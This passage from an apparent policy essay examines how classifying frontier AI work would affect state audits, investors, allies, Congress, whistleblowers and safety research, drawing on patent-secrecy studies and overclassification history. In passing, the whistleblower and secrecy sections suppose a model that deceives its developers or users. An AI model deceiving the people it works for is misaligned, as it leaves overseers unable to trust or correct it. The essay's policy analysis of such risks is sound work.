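Information can also flow from the states to Washington. California officials may pass incident reports to the federal government or the state legislature, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and national security (Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025)). A federal agency that received a report could classify its analysis of it, and the state might never see that analysis.

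Illinois's audits would be harder to reconcile with classification. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, from 2028 a large developer must give its auditor whatever the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can set its own security rules for this access, but they could not allow an uncleared auditor to see classified material, and Illinois can't order a federal agency to grant a clearance. The auditor would have to certify the commercial part of the company and note that it could not examine the rest. State officials would know little more than the public, since they receive the same redacted report (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

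### Investors and rival companies

Federal securities rules bar companies from including classified information in their public filings. A company must instead file a statement from the responsible agency, so investors at least learn that something is missing. A separate rule lets a listed company delay reporting a serious cyberattack if the attorney general finds that prompt disclosure would endanger national security.

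Investors in arms manufacturers are used to companies keeping some of their work secret. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on a classified aircraft programme without telling shareholders what the programme was, so they couldn't judge whether more losses were coming. An AI company that did a tenth of its business in secret could probably report in the same way. But investors in an AI company are paying mostly for its lead over competitors, which would be much harder to judge if officials classified its training methods.

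Competitors mostly learn from each other through papers, products and people who change jobs. California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, which is partly why ideas have spread quickly between its companies. If the government classified AI methods, an engineer could still change jobs but couldn't use those methods at the new company unless the company had a facility clearance and the government agreed that it needed them.

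Classification could also help companies share some information. If one developer discovered that a common safety technique failed under a particular attack, officials could brief cleared staff at the others without alerting hackers. At present the developer must either tell everyone or tell a few competitors it trusts. But officials would have to know which companies used the technique, and smaller developers, which often have no cleared staff, would hear last.

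### Allied governments

A Foreign Office minister told MPs on 3 December that Britain's AI Security Institute tests the world's most capable models before release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The institute can test them only if the companies agree. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

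If the model or the important facts about it were classified, the US government would decide who could see them. This could benefit close allies. The US and Britain have exchanged secrets under formal agreements for decades, and a British tester with the right clearance might learn more from the NSA than a company would volunteer. But Britain could not normally pass the information on without American consent, so Parliament would not benefit. Countries outside the closest intelligence partnerships would probably lose the most.

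An American law on secret AI research could push allies into expensive programmes of their own, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did with Britain, unless Congress wrote an exception for them at the start. British scientists had helped build the first atomic bomb, but the Act cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, and Congress didn't allow close co-operation again until 1958.

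### Congress

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, so classification could let some of them learn more. Officials can tell the intelligence committees things in private that they would never put in a public report, and companies might speak more freely there too. But the committees on commerce and science, which write most technology laws, usually receive less. Legislators can also do little with a secret briefing if their advisers aren't cleared to discuss it.

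A legislator who wants to pass a law also has to persuade voters and colleagues who haven't seen the classified information. Senator Mark Warner's remark about Mythos and classified systems had such an effect because he made it in a public hearing. The Constitution protects what members say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers into the record. Few members have done the same, because those who reveal secrets may lose the agencies' trust and be disciplined by their colleagues.

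### Whistleblowers

Broad classification would probably affect whistleblowers most. California now bars a frontier developer from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state law. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. From January, Illinois will protect employees who report violations of its own law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. California's new protections don't cover an employee who goes to a newspaper, but that employee usually risks a lawsuit and the loss of a career rather than prison.

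If an employee's concern involves classified information, they can take it only to people who are cleared to hear it. That usually excludes state attorneys general, regardless of state law, and always excludes journalists. Telling a journalist could be a crime.

The main alternative is a federal procedure that Congress created in 1998 for employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies.

1. The employee takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, the official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency.
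2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible.
3. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee can still approach the committees, but must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency's instructions on doing so securely.

This three-week procedure is quick but fits AI companies badly. An urgent concern has to involve some aspect of a federal intelligence activity, such as its funding or operation. Suppose an engineer discovers that a model has been deceiving its developers and that managers have hidden this from the public. If the CIA uses the model, the engineer can argue that the concern qualifies. If the model is sold only to businesses, an inspector general could reasonably reply that the complaint concerns a private company,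 even if the methods are classified. Contractors can also complain to the Pentagon's inspector general about waste, lawbreaking or dangers to the public connected with a defence contract. That would help some engineers, but not everyone who knew a classified method.

Officials can also dispute whether a complaint is an "urgent concern." In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president after Justice Department lawyers advised that it didn't qualify. Congress received the complaint a few weeks later, after a public fight, and has since tried to give inspectors general the final decision on what qualifies.

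Retaliation is also harder to fight. Federal rules forbid agencies from revoking a clearance to punish a lawful disclosure, but in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court left the merits of clearance decisions largely to the executive branch. An engineer who loses a clearance can no longer do the job, and a court is unlikely to restore the clearance.

Classified channels have one advantage for whistleblowers. Someone who knows of a dangerous, unfixed weakness can describe it in full to an inspector general without making it public. Today, that person may have to choose between staying vague and revealing something that could help an attacker.

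### What economists have measured

The best data on how government secrecy affects research come from patents, because the Patent Office records when an inventor applied and when the public could read the patent. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross studied the US patent secrecy programme during the Second World War. Officials put secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, mostly in advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

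Gross found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, as officials intended. They also made the secret inventions harder to turn into products and slowed later inventions that built on them. Companies that received orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the change lasted until at least 1960, fifteen years after the orders ended.

Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gabriele Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri examined the peacetime system in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2024). They matched patents that had been under secrecy orders with similar patents that had not, then counted how many later patents cited each one and how many used similar language. The secret patents had far fewer of both. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because nobody can cite a patent they aren't allowed to read, but it persisted after officials lifted the orders. The economists describe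 the result as a lost generation of inventions.

Neither study is an experiment, because officials chose which inventions to keep secret. A torpedo part, for example, may lead to few civilian inventions even if it isn't secret. Matching inventions by field and date reduces this problem but can't fully correct for it. Still, the two studies cover different periods and use different methods, and both found that the effects outlasted the secrecy.

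The numbers apply only partly to AI. Without a secrecy order, those inventors would have published their patents, whereas AI companies already keep their most valuable methods secret. Classifying a method that a company would never have revealed would deprive outside researchers of little. The studies are a better guide to the methods that companies do publish, and to how companies would react. If officials classified one line of AI research, developers might move their people to other lines to avoid the restrictions, as wartime companies did, which would discourage the work the government considered most important.

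### Officials classify too much

Estimates of a narrow secrecy rule's effects should allow for the rule to grow. Thomas Kean, who led the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. In 2004 a senior Pentagon security official, Carol Haave, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of all classification decisions were excessive. Two years later, Congress's auditors checked 111 classified Pentagon documents. They questioned the classification of 29, or 26 per cent, and found marking errors in 92.

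The two estimates are impressions, and the auditors didn't choose their documents at random, so no one knows the true rate. But the people who run the system mostly agree that too much is classified. In January 2022 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two senators that flaws in the classification system were harming national security by making it harder to share information with allies and the public.

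Incentives explain much of the overclassification. Officials may lose their careers for wrongly leaving something unmarked, but they almost never face consequences for marking too much. AI would make the problem worse, because officials who don't know the field would find it safest to classify anything that looked advanced.

Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, mistakes or embarrassment. This rule is hard to enforce when the people who might object can't read the document. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. About half a century later, a victim's daughter obtained the report and found much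 about poor maintenance and almost nothing about the secret equipment. A later court rejected the families' claim of fraud because the Air Force might honestly have thought that details of the aircraft were sensitive, but the families had still gone without a safety report they could have used.

### Secrets that flow into the companies

Secret information has also begun to flow from the government to AI companies. On 8 December *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA is giving leading American AI companies some top-secret intelligence on China's AI work to help them keep their lead. The *Post* called this "a significant shift in practice", as quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026).

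The briefings appear to depart from a long-standing policy that American spy agencies don't give companies foreign trade secrets to help them compete. A 2014 directive from President Obama allowed agencies to collect foreign commercial secrets for national security but not to give American companies an advantage, and President Biden repeated the rule in 2022. The US government had also accused China for years of stealing designs to benefit Chinese companies, and in 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support online theft of that kind.

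Whether the CIA has broken with the policy depends on what it tells the companies. Warning them that Chinese hackers are targeting a particular data centre would be ordinary protection, which NSPM-11 encourages. Describing how DeepSeek trains its next model would be much closer to what the policy forbids. Officials could defend even that as national security, because they now regard a lead in AI as a security matter in itself. But the same argument would excuse Chinese agencies that steal from Anthropic, so the briefings make American complaints about theft less persuasive.

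The briefings also bring classified information into companies that mostly don't have any. Employees who attend will have to keep what they learn from colleagues, and if they use it to improve a model, the government can argue that part of the improved model is classified. A few executives will know things about Chinese AI that independent researchers can't check. When those executives tell Congress that strict safety rules would let China take the lead, their listeners won't be able to tell whether the claim is based on good intelligence or commercial interest.

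The briefings are strong evidence that the CIA treats frontier AI as a security matter, because an agency doesn't lightly share top-secret analysis or set aside an old policy. They are weaker evidence that officials want to classify what the companies produce. If anything, they show that the government is loosening control of its own secrets so that companies can move faster.

### What secrecy could protect, and what it could hide

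The best reason to classify a company's work is to slow theft. Fewer people know a classified method, and those who do have been vetted and work on monitored networks. They face heavier penalties for a breach than they would for breaking an employment contract. If a method gave the United States a year's lead, delaying China from copying it by even six months could be valuable. Gross found that wartime orders kept technology out of sight, which suggests that government secrecy can work, at least for a few years and in a country where almost everyone accepts the need for it.

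Secrecy might also lead companies to tell officials more. Anthropic refused to give Byrne's committee the evidence behind METR's report because that evidence could help competitors. A company might give the same evidence to a classified office whose staff could go to prison for leaking it. This would help the government, since METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of staff. However, it is already a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets that companies give them in confidence, so classification would add less protection than it seems to. Companies may also fear what officials would do with the information more than they fear a leak.

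Classification would give the government control of evidence it has a stake in. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies want the newest models quickly. If a secret test showed that a model they had just bought sometimes deceived its users, they would also decide who found out. When a company hides such a result, an outside evaluator, a state regulator or a former employee may still reveal it, but if the result were classified, they would need the government's permission.

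Classification would also split safety research in two. Cleared researchers would know about the worst failures but could discuss them with few people, while everyone else would work on problems that the cleared group might already have solved. Some division is tolerable in nuclear weapons research, where the government runs the laboratories and employs most of the experts. But AI safety researchers are scattered across companies, universities and nonprofits in many countries, and many of them could never get an American clearance.

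### Dangerous results or whole methods

Most of these drawbacks depend on what officials choose to classify. They could classify only the dangerous details of what a model can do, or they could classify the methods that make models better. Both options have serious supporters, but they would affect outsiders very differently.

| | Dangerous test results | Training methods |
|---|---|---|
| What officials would mark secret | Working attacks, weapon instructions, test questions | Unpublished ways to make models more capable or cheaper |
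| What outsiders could still learn | That a model is dangerous, and roughly how dangerous | What the finished model does |
| Who would lose most | Uncleared evaluators and readers of system cards | Foreign staff, academics and engineers who change jobs |
| When the secrecy could end | When software makers fix the flaw, or once the details are widely known | When competitors find the method themselves |
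| Main danger | Officials also hide results that are only embarrassing | Research slows and safety work splits |

Classifying dangerous results resembles what careful security researchers already do when they find a software flaw. They usually tell the maker, wait a set time for a repair and then publish. Executive Order 13526 lets an official name an event that ends the secrecy, so a working attack could be classified until the flaw is fixed. The public would still learn that an AI model had found the flaw. Some biological results might have to stay secret for decades, because no one can repair the human body against a new virus the way a company repairs software.

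A rule of this kind would do the least harm if officials had to disclose that each classified test took place, whether the model crossed the danger threshold, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. METR kept a similar right in its arrangement with Anthropic, which let it disclose that redactions existed and whether they mattered. But so far the administration has kept even its unclassified rules for testing models private.

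Classifying methods would protect more valuable information, but for less time and with much greater drawbacks. Competitors often find the same methods within months or a few years. Until then, the secrecy would mainly burden people working in American AI research. Classification would make the most sense for a method that no competitor was close to finding, but officials would struggle to judge this from outside.

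Evidence about the speed of AI research belongs to both groups. The material that Anthropic removed from METR's report probably revealed something about its methods, since the company thought it could help competitors. But it was also the best evidence on whether AI has begun to improve itself quickly, which regulators, allies and voters have good reason to want. Officials told to classify methods would classify all of it, while officials told to classify dangerous results would have to decide whether the speed of a company's research is itself a dangerous capability. Neither the state laws nor the federal classification order settles that question.
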